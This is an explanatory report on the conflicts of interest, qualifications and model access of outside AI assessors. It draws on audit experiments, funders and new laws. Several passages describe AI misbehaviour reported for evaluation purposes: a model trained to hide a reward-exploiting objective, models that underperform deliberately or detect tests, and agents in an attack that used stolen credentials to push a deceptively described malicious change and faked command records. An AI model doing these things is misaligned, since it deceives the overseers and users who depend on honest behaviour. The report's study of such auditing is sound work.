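- The assessor gains from a good result or loses from a bad one.
- This stake changes what it reports.
- Concern for its reputation doesn't cancel the effect.
- Readers can't correct for the effect themselves.

Assessors of AI systems can have a stake in the result even if they receive no money. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers take part in assessments voluntarily and that assessors' access to future models depends on good relations with developers. An assessor may therefore feel pressure to soften its findings. A flat fee removes the direct reward for a good result, but the assessor can still hope for another contract.

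An assessor with no ties to the company may still have an interest in the result. A non-profit whose donors worry about catastrophe might raise more money after an alarming finding, and a government institute might have ministers who want a national company to do well. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of political as well as commercial influence. A reader should give less weight to alarming results from an assessor who profits from them.

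The premise that a stake in the result changes what assessors report is harder to test, because researchers have to know the true answer. Pollution is one of the few subjects where they have been able to determine it.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

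The old system's written rules were sensible. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, and an audit firm could audit a factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for false reports. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost around 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

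The researchers took 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat and chose about half of them by lottery for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited factories of this class, repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.
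- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old system. The auditors of these factories did not know that their readings might be repeated.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but re-checks found that only 41 per cent did. Auditors placed 73 per cent of factories in a narrow band just below the limit, while the re-checks placed 19 per cent there. The auditors seem to have invented figures that were low enough to pass but not so low that they would attract attention.

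Across all pollutants, 56 per cent of the re-checked readings under the old system met the limit, and auditors falsely reported compliance for another 29 per cent. The new system reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. If no auditor failed a legal reading, auditors passed about 65 per cent of the illegal readings under the old system and 14 per cent under the new one, close to the 60 and 20 per cent in the calculation above. On the same assumption, an auditor's report of compliance raised the probability that a reading was legal from 56 to 66 per cent under the old system, and from 62 to 92 per cent under the new one.

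Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come merely from more honest firms joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories again. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new system, mostly because the dirtiest factories reduced their pollution. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The regulator's approach to enforcement probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Factories apparently reduced pollution when an honest report was likely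 to lead to a penalty.

The average reduction in pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting. It falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, although they give reasons to think those readings were real. They also tested the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this change helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They tentatively estimate a cost of $1,300 per factory and a benefit of $7,300.

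### From factories to AI companies

Duflo and colleagues believe that all markets for outside auditing have the same basic conflict of interest, but they caution that their results may not apply elsewhere. The most useful lesson for AI is that the same audit firms reported differently when someone other than the company being audited chose them, paid them and checked their work. A company can't rule out bias just by showing that its assessors are respectable.

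The 80 per cent reduction doesn't apply directly to AI assessment. Gujarat's auditors sold cheap, standard reports that the regulator hardly read, whereas many AI assessors publish under their own names and compete on the quality of their research, so they are less likely to invent numbers. Bias might instead lead them to soften their wording or not to propose a test, which is harder to detect.

AI evaluations are also harder to re-check than chimney emissions, which a second team can measure with the same instrument. Two red teams may reach different results because one is more skilled. Contracts could require AI assessors to keep their prompts and transcripts so that someone else can at least check the grading.

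Random assignment requires a pool of assessors to draw from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more firms wanted to take part than the researchers could use. AI has a few dozen assessment organisations worldwide, and a random draw for a specialist in biological misuse might have only two or three candidates. An AI assessor also has to learn how a company's systems work. Financial auditors have the same difficulty, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for longer than a year.

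The other difference is the regulator. An accurate report may not change an AI company's behaviour if nobody can penalise the company and its customers don't care about the findings.

### Reputation and rotation

An assessor known for false reports should eventually lose its customers if they want the truth, but in Gujarat they mostly wanted to pass. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even there, but this was not enough to keep audits accurate across the market. Reputation should work better where a few large firms have a lot to lose, as in American financial auditing and credit rating, though the researchers note that recent US history suggests it is still not enough without regulatory oversight.

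They cite two studies of credit ratings that support this view. In one, Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside the same agency and found that the surveillance team was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings. In the other, Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

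Financial auditors can also grow too comfortable with a client. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang studied this in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), using Chinese data on the corrections that auditors had required. Outsiders normally see only a company's final accounts. Chinese rules require the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to a colleague after a fixed number of years, so companies have little control over the timing. Corrections were more frequent in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first.

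The departing partner may have been more careful because a successor would soon read the files, which resembles the threat of a re-check in Gujarat. The company still chose and paid the audit firm, so rotation seems to help even without a new payment system. However, the study is not a randomised experiment, and it can't show whether the extra care lasts.

Readers could correct for bias if they knew its size. If they knew that 60 per cent of unsafe systems passed, they would lower their estimate from 92 per cent to 79. But measuring that rate requires a collection of AI systems already known to be safe or unsafe, and nobody has one. When a tie is disclosed, readers can therefore infer the possible direction of the bias but not its size.

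### Remedies and their costs

**Limits on income from one client** are common in other fields, typically at 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. A firm with equal fees from every client needs at least ten clients to meet a 10 per cent limit and seven to meet a 15 per cent limit. A specialist that worked only for Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, with equal fees from each, would get 20 per cent from each and exceed both limits. Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher threshold, or assessors that also have other kinds of client.

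A large consultancy would meet the limit easily, but it might hope to sell the same company far more lucrative services. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want assurance kept strictly separate from other work, such as consulting. Companies would then lose advice from the people who know their weaknesses best.

**Bans on owning shares** are simple in principle but can be hard to apply. Former employees of a private company may be unable to sell quickly, and almost anyone with a pension may own a little of a listed AI company through an index fund. Brundage and colleagues would apply a ban to lead auditors and let other team members keep their shares if they disclose them. They treat indirect holdings separately, because a tester whose fund has 1 per cent of its money in the company has little to gain from a favourable report.

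**Cooling-off periods** make people wait before moving between a company and its assessor, in either direction. They reduce the temptation to please a future employer or protect former colleagues. AI models change every few months, so someone who has to wait two years may return with outdated knowledge. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task instead of leading the audit. A company could abuse this by appointing a respectable person as leader in name only while the subcontractor does the real work. Requiring the leader to sign the findings might help, and Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that a similar requirement improved financial audits.

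**Pooled funds** break the link between a company's payment and its own assessor. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies contribute to a common AI Assessment Fund, and that the Frontier Model Forum convene its founding members to start it. For example, a levy of 0.1 per cent on $50 billion of annual revenue would raise $50 million a year. But if the companies jointly control the fund, an assessor that upsets the whole industry could still lose its income. To prevent this, the fund would need managers whom the companies can't dismiss.

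**Assignment by a third party** stops companies from shopping for a lenient assessor, but it also keeps them from choosing a good one and may require them to share secrets with a firm they don't trust. The third party could let a company reject an assessor for a stated reason, such as the assessor's work for a competitor, but not choose the replacement.

These remedies work better together. Duflo and colleagues explain that higher pay alone leaves room for secret side payments, while re-checks alone leave auditors with a reason to seem lenient so that the factory will hire them again. Random assignment alone doesn't help if the fee is too low to cover the work. If an AI fund paid assessors well but let each company pick its own, the assessors would still have a reason to seem lenient.

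Brundage and colleagues also mention that insurers, regulators or large customers could pay assessors. Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, but in January 2026 they called for progress by the end of the year. The White House accord of September did not create a common auditor, and the legal rules on appointment vary by jurisdiction.

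The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, tackles some of these problems through contracts. Brundage and colleagues describe it as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. In their account, it covers independence in several ways:

- Payment must not depend on the result.
- Evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.
- Evaluators decide on their own methods, including the metrics and what counts as success or failure, so they don't just confirm the company's approach.

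AEF-1 also covers disclosure of the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work and the limits on access and publication. The Forum's founding members include METR, SecureBio and Transluce, so assessors largely wrote the rules for themselves. The rules therefore draw on practical experience, but outside enforcement becomes more important. A contract can also meet the ban on fees that depend on results by offering a flat fee, yet still put pressure on the assessor to be lenient, because everyone involved knows that the client won't commission another report after a harsh one.

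### Who funds the assessors in 2026

METR is the clearest example of an assessor that refuses company money. METR stated on its website in November 2026 that it had not accepted funding from AI companies and could not accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts METR's share at about $17 million of the $38 million raised for joint work with the research organisation RAND.

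The companies METR assesses still give it access to their models and a significant amount of free use. If a developer withdrew these, METR could lose the ability to test that developer's unreleased models, however much money it had. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, acknowledged in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". It was then open to donations from some employees of AI companies, though not from senior decision-makers, provided these made up less than half of its funding. The present ban is much stricter.

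An assessor that refuses company money may be more independent but have fewer people to find flaws. Barnes wrote that recruitment was the main constraint on METR's work and that fundraising partly limited recruitment, especially given what AI companies pay.

Apollo Research takes the opposite approach. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and says it generally asks for market rates from the parties it works for. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, and it takes no miscellaneous grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in an organisation can't work on its evaluation. These rules cover grants and financial interests, but the company being evaluated is still the customer and can hire a different evaluator next time.

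An assessor can also depend too much on one donor. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress and runs benchmarks, relies mainly on donations. Epoch AI's *Support Us* lists three grants from Coefficient Giving in 2026, totalling about $26 million, including $22.7 million in October. A limit on income from any one client would not cover these grants, because Coefficient Giving is not a client. Coefficient Giving doesn't sell the models that Epoch AI tests, so the conflict is less direct than if a developer were paying, but an organisation that gets most of its money from one source may still hesitate to contradict that source.

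Governments pay for their own institutes. Brundage and colleagues put the AI Security Institute's annual funding at £66 million, which makes it far more financially secure than a non-profit that has to find new donors every few years. The institute still needs developers to cooperate to test their models before release.

### Would strict rules exclude the experts?

A critic could reply that the people best able to assess frontier AI have mostly worked for the companies that build it, and many still own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that organisations dedicated to safety assessment employ only a few hundred people full-time. Excluding everyone who has worked for AI companies or owns shares in them could leave too few assessors. *Ecosystem Requirements*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, raises a similar concern that overly strict professional credentials could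 artificially limit the supply of evaluators.

The belief calculation partly supports the critic. Suppose a rule replaces an expert who holds shares in the developer, and who passes 60 per cent of unsafe systems, with an independent beginner who passes 70 per cent. A pass would then raise the reader's belief that the system is safe from 70 to 76 per cent, instead of 79, so the rule would make the assessment less informative even though it removed a conflict of interest.

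Independence rules can treat tasks differently. If a former OpenAI engineer who holds shares in the company finds a way round a filter, she can show others how to repeat it, so her shares matter little. They matter much more if she reports that she found nothing, because nobody can easily check how hard she tried. She could therefore help attack the system, while someone without shares decides how much effort is enough, records what the team left out and signs the conclusion.

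The shortage of experts may also ease. Brundage and colleagues propose training academics, including graduate students, who have many of the necessary technical skills and could use the income. This would take time, and it would need its own cooling-off rules because some students will want jobs at AI companies afterwards. Meanwhile, they want assessors to justify and prominently disclose any departure from normal independence rules. The shortage may justify letting a shareholder join the team, but the team should still disclose that she owns shares.

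## Qualifications of assessors and the rules for appointing them

An assessor testing a bank's chatbot needs to know how to attack it, as well as having no ties to the bank. The title of assessor tells the bank's manager very little about that skill, because in most places anyone can claim the title and sell AI audits without a licence or relevant experience. The EU has a voluntary code with criteria for assessors, Illinois and California passed laws about them in 2026, and a bill in the US Congress would license some of them.

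### What an assessor has to be good at

Much of an assessor's work is measurement. An assessor who knows no statistics may treat 100 answers to each of 50 prompts as 5,000 independent tests, or report an attack success rate without checking how often the judge that scored the attacks was wrong.

An assessor's skill at attacking systems matters at least as much. CAISI's test agent seemed much more secure before more skilled attackers tried it. When an assessor reports no weaknesses, readers can't tell from the report alone whether the system is secure or the assessor lacked skill.

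The assessment team also needs someone who knows the subject being tested. A language model that grades answers for detail and confidence may give full marks to virus-growing instructions that leave out an essential step, but a virologist would notice the omission. In cyber security, someone has to run the attack code to see whether it works.

Even an expert attacker may not know how AI models can distort test results. A penetration tester, who breaks into clients' computers with their permission, may have 20 years' experience with banks but never have tested a system that behaves better when it detects a test. The tester might not think to check whether the model underperformed deliberately or got the answers by cheating.

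Few people are good at all of this, so it makes more sense to judge the competence of a team than of each person. The team also has to keep secrets, because it may hold working jailbreaks and details of unreleased models, and a small non-profit might be easier to steal from than OpenAI. Some tests need people with security clearances. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that outside testers lack the clearances and the capacity to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He is promoting his own bill for such reviews, but few would dispute the point about clearances.

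Finally, a team needs enough people and time. SecureBio's biologists had only four business days with Astra, which limited what they could do with their expertise.

### What accreditation covers

Other industries check competence through accreditation, in which an official body assesses the organisations that do the testing. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the main standard for laboratories, a laboratory that measures lead in drinking water has to show that its staff are competent, that its methods work and that it knows how uncertain its results are. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, sends experts to observe its work. The accreditation covers only a listed set of tests, so a laboratory accredited only to test for lead can't claim accreditation for a bacteria test. Similarly, a firm that offers AI red teaming "from an accredited laboratory" may be accredited for a different kind of test.

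ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection bodies, which rely more on professional judgement than testing laboratories do. A lift inspector, for example, looks at a cable and decides whether it will last another year. The 2012 edition classifies inspection bodies by independence, from firms with no link to the makers or users of what they inspect to departments that inspect only for their own parent company. Red teaming is closer to inspection than to a laboratory test such as measuring lead, because two competent red teamers can reasonably try different approaches.

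ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. Their auditors check whether a company has sensible procedures for managing AI risks and follows them, but don't test whether its products resist attack. A company could hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from a qualified auditor even if its chatbot were easy to jailbreak.

Certificates for penetration testers come closest to testing attack skill. Candidates for OffSec's OSCP have just under 24 hours to break into a set of machines and another 24 to write a report, so the exam is hard to pass without that skill. But its targets are conventional computers, and someone who passes may not know how to get a chatbot to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

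### Planted faults

A more direct way to check assessors is to give them a system with known faults and count how many they find. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit errors in the programs that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective. The fourth had less access than the others, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill.

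Planted faults can also show roughly how many real faults an assessor missed. Suppose someone plants ten faults in the bank's assistant, and the assessor finds eight of them, along with 12 faults nobody planted. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the 12 are about 80 per cent of the real faults, so there are about 15 in total and the assessor missed about three.

Real faults may well be harder to find than planted ones, since people tend to plant faults they already know how to look for. Ten faults are also a small sample, so an assessor who found all ten could still miss up to 26 per cent of such faults (the 95 per cent upper bound). The exam becomes less useful once past candidates describe it to future ones, so somebody has to keep inventing new faults.

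### Several teams, one system

Laboratories regularly test identical samples to see whether their results agree. The organiser of such a comparison often gives each laboratory a score,

z = (x − X) / σ,

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the accepted value and σ is the spread that the organiser considers tolerable. By convention, a score beyond 3 in either direction means that something went wrong. If X is 8 per cent and σ is 2 points, a team that reports an attack success rate of 15 per cent gets 3.5 and has some explaining to do.

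An organiser can test water laboratories with a sample whose lead content is known, but nobody knows a chatbot's true attack success rate, so an organiser testing AI evaluators might score each team against the median result. Suppose four teams use a crude pattern-matching judge and report rates of around 31 per cent, while a fifth reads the answers by hand and reports 2 per cent. The median would be about 31 per cent, so the only team with the right answer would fail. Agreement between teams is therefore good evidence only if their methods don't share the same weakness, and when teams disagree, somebody has to read the transcripts.

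Government institutes have run joint tests since November 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes tried out common methods on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In a later exercise led by Singapore, institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, from French to Telugu, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The most noticeable disagreement was between automated judges and human reviewers, who sometimes classified the same answers differently. Results also varied between languages, but each language needed its own reviewers, so some of the variation could come from the reviewers rather than the models. A third exercise covered AI agents. These exercises were mainly meant to improve methods, and institutes could not fail them.

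The institutes' network, NAAIMES, has ten members, including Kenya, Japan and the European Union. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first best-practice guidance, which it completed in time for a 2026 meeting in Seoul. The guidance covers how third-party evaluators should define a test's purpose, choose benchmarks, bring out a model's abilities and decide what to log. It also covers the settings and scoring rules that must match before two results can be compared. Checking these would have exposed the difference between the four teams and the fifth.

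Members have also published separate papers on questions that the network considers open. France's institute advises evaluators who are short of time to first identify the decision the test should inform and the result that would change it, and then to begin with light tests. Singapore's institute discusses how to test a whole system instead of a model. AISI reports that the network will turn to agents next. The Hugging Face attack had just shown that there is much to examine in them.

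### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

The outside review of that attack is the best-documented case of how much work an AI assessment can take. Some accounts describe it as a review by two organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explain that a single team carried it out, made up of two METR employees and a Redwood employee working under contract to METR. The copy of the report on Redwood's website identifies the Redwood employee, Ryan Greenblatt, as Redwood's chief scientist. The two descriptions are compatible, but the review does not amount to two organisations reaching the same findings separately.

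The team had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, from 29 to 31 July. During that visit it reviewed about 285 transcripts, which record what individual agents did and how they reasoned. The team pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited it back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August. By the end it had about 1,300 transcripts.

They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another, including about 63,000 short messages. Reading these short messages at ten seconds each would have taken 175 hours, nearly all the time three people have in six ten-hour days, and left no time for the transcripts. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If the average was two million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read them all.

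The reviewers delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided roughly $400,000 worth of computing for free, and by the last visit let the team process up to 400 million tokens a minute. The agents wrote well over 1,000 pages of analysis, itself too much for three people to check properly.

Some of the analysis was wrong. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the reviewers didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's software under an innocent-looking description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second Sol agent, asked to look again, suggested that the first might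 have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

About 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack were running on Sol, so the reviewers were relying on a model that had recently taken part in the behaviour they were investigating. They didn't catch it lying, but Wijk and colleagues aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. They also found faked records of commands in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts. These were all small and easy to spot, but the reviewers could have missed more skilful fakes.

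To check whether its data were complete, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. It estimated that it had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the messages, though parts of many transcripts were missing. A team made up only of hackers might have skipped a simple statistical check like this.

Wijk and colleagues think that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors, but that the review would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI. Both claims are probably right. More days would have helped only up to a point, since even a year is well short of 65 years. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged in July that a full investigation of an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months.

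An assessor who relies on AI analysts must be competent at checking their work. Planting faults would work for this too. The reviewers could have given readers a measured error rate instead of a warning by hiding 50 invented episodes of deception among the transcripts and counting how many Sol reported and how many it excused.

### The EU's criteria

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements for the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". These requirements have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

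Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators, as well as their own teams, test their models. The evaluators need significant expertise in the risk they are testing, and skill and experience in evaluating models. They also need appropriate information security and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. These criteria cover most of the abilities an assessor needs, but the company decides whether a candidate meets them.

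A company may skip the external test in two cases. The first is when its model is at least about as safe as one that has already gone through the process. The second is when it looked early for a qualified evaluator and found none, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. It then has to take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is understandable because so few specialists are available, but it gives companies a reason not to look very hard. For example, a company could offer a low fee and four days of access, and may well get no applicants.

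### Illinois and California

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the law, SB 315, as going a significant step further than those of California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that SB 315's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the other two laws. The law applies to large frontier developers, which MS Law Group (2026) describes as companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

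The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but yearly audits don't start until 1 January 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The developer hires the auditor, who must be qualified, independent and without a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft. These conditions leave much room for disagreement about what "qualified" means.

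Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from self-reporting to independent verification. However, the auditor checks only whether the developer complies with its own published safety framework. If the framework promises only a weekly review of misuse alerts, a developer that reviews them once a week complies. This kind of audit requires skill in reading records and interviewing staff, and the auditor might never try a jailbreak.

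California has done almost the reverse. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which concerns "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems and models. The office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, describes a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency, with requirements to ensure that these organisations have suitable expertise. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version would have set up a commission to publish standards for AI auditors. The signed law gives the work to the existing agency instead.

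Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported. A registry makes it easier to find out who claims to be an AI auditor and, if the state can remove people from it, to stop them from making that claim. But an auditor can meet those standards without being good at finding flaws in chatbots.

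Illinois requires an audit but describes the auditor in general terms. California sets out more detailed criteria for assessors, although it does not require anyone to hire one. A sensible way for a developer covered by the Illinois law to show that its auditor is qualified would be to choose an organisation that meets California's criteria.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in July 2026. It combines compulsory assessment with licences and provides for two separate reviews. The *compliance audit* resembles the one in Illinois. Its auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. A big consultancy that had hired a few specialists for an earlier job could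 probably meet this requirement.

*Independent verification* is more demanding and applies only to the largest developers. The verifier must judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate and report at least every six months. It needs a licence from a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. To get one, it submits a plan that sets out its methods, how it will keep them up to date, and the technical qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary can ask panels of experts in particular risks for advice on whether to grant the licence.

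The bill doesn't require verifiers to have a degree, pass an exam or employ a minimum number of staff. They would still need unusual expertise, because safeguards count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier would have to estimate how much good a model will do as well as how much harm. Virologists and security specialists aren't trained to do that, and economists who could attempt it would disagree widely.

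| Rules | Who has to be assessed | Who chooses the assessor | When it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories, for models with systemic risk | The company | In force |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | The company | Audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Nobody, as it is voluntary | Whoever wants an assessment | 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | The company | A year after enactment |
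| FRONTIER Act, verification | The same, with over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | The company, from a list of licensed verifiers | A year after the first suitable licence |

None of these rules assigns assessors at random, as the Gujarat experiment did, or lets a third party choose them. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, because it limits the company's choice to licensed verifiers and allows the Under Secretary to order an extra assessment, for example to check an earlier result.

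The bill is a long way from becoming law. The House referred it to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Since then, the Democrats have won both houses of Congress, and Trahan has been rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, a member will have to reintroduce it.

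The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the Illinois law among those that the original bill would override. Trahan's outline of 19 November would override only weaker state laws and keep more protective ones, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported, but no bill text had followed a week later. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants broader coverage, with compulsory audits for all frontier developers, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

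### Whether to license assessors now

Opponents of early accreditation fear that it will freeze immature methods. If a standard written in 2024 had required assessors to run a fixed list of published jailbreaks, an accredited firm in 2026 might still be running them and giving excellent marks to models trained on the list. Accreditation also costs money, which favours large firms. A September paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warns of capture and "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

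Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply that it licenses verifiers without prescribing their methods. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the Act for keeping detailed technical standards out of the law. Fathom (2026), which developed and promotes this model of verification, makes the same argument and adds that the government can revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves inadequate.

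A verifier can lose its licence if its methods become obsolete, so one that kept testing with jailbreaks from 2024 would be at risk. Methods could still become fixed in practice, because nervous applicants will copy plans that won a licence the year before. ISO/IEC 17025 is similarly flexible. It lets a laboratory develop its own methods if it can show that they work, which is hard to do for AI.

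The threat of losing a licence may be weaker than it looks. The bill also allows revocation when models that a verifier approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had flagged the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. But somebody has to discover the inadequate safeguards, and disasters are too rare to expose them reliably. Suppose a careless verifier approves five unsafe models, each with a 2 per cent chance a year of causing a disaster. The chance that none causes one within three years is 0.98^15, or about 74 per cent. Lawsuits by injured people would expose few bad assessments either, because the bill protects licensed verifiers from nearly all suits over such disasters. The Under Secretary would catch far more bad work if she routinely used her power to have another team repeat an assessment.

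Letting any firm assess AI systems also has drawbacks. Suppose 30 firms offer AI assessments and 20 of them are competent. A licensing exam that passes 90 per cent of the competent firms and 20 per cent of the others would license 18 competent firms and two incompetent ones. A company that picked a licensed firm at random would then have a 90 per cent chance of getting a competent assessor, up from 67 per cent without the exam. But the exam would also exclude two competent firms, which would be a problem if they were the only ones that knew about viruses. And a company looking for an easy pass could still seek out the two incompetent firms that were licensed.

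The case for some form of licence is stronger now that Illinois has made audits compulsory. Until 2026, most customers for AI assessments wanted to learn about their models. From 2028, some will mainly want an auditor's signature, and they will be able to buy it from anyone who can plausibly claim to be qualified. Legislators can largely avoid the danger of fixed methods by requiring assessors to show what they can find instead of prescribing how they look for it. Every year, a government institute could give each applicant a model with newly planted faults and publish the share each one found. Firms would then pass or fail on how many faults they found, regardless of their certificates or how familiar their methods were.

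## What assessors may see and publish

Suppose the bank hires an independent assessor who is good at breaking chatbots. If it gives her only a customer's login for a week, she might honestly report that she found no leaks while the bank's engineers knew of three. If it instead lets her work in its offices, read the logs and question the engineers, she might find all three but have a contract that forbids her to mention them. Readers can therefore learn little from her report unless they know what the bank let her see and publish.

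### What each degree of access can reveal

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three degrees of access to a model.

With *black-box access*, an assessor can only send inputs and read outputs. This can reveal jailbreaks and harmful answers, but the assessor may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. The company can reduce this risk by providing a version of the model that doesn't refuse, or by sharing the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. If the model works out the right answer in its reasoning and then gives a wrong one, it is probably underperforming on purpose. OpenAI gave METR the "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol and access to its raw chain of thought.

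With *grey-box access*, the assessor can also see some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. This helps her find rare failures. Suppose a certain ten-word reply would reveal a customer's address, and the assistant has a 40 per cent chance of choosing each word in turn. The probability of the whole reply is 0.4^10, or about 1 in 10,000. An assessor who can only send queries would need nearly 30,000 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. One who can see the word probabilities could calculate the reply's probability in a single pass. However, she would have to think of the reply first, and other wordings might leak the same address.

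With *white-box access*, an assessor can read everything inside the model and retrain it. She can calculate an attack instead of guessing one by using gradients, which show how the output would change if any number in the network or the input changed slightly. Retraining can bring out an ability that prompts did not. If a model fails a chemistry test but passes after brief training on unrelated tasks, it probably already knew the chemistry, whereas passing after training on the test's own answers would not show this. Heidari and colleagues found that readings of a model's internal activity can also suggest that it recognises a test, even when it doesn't say so.

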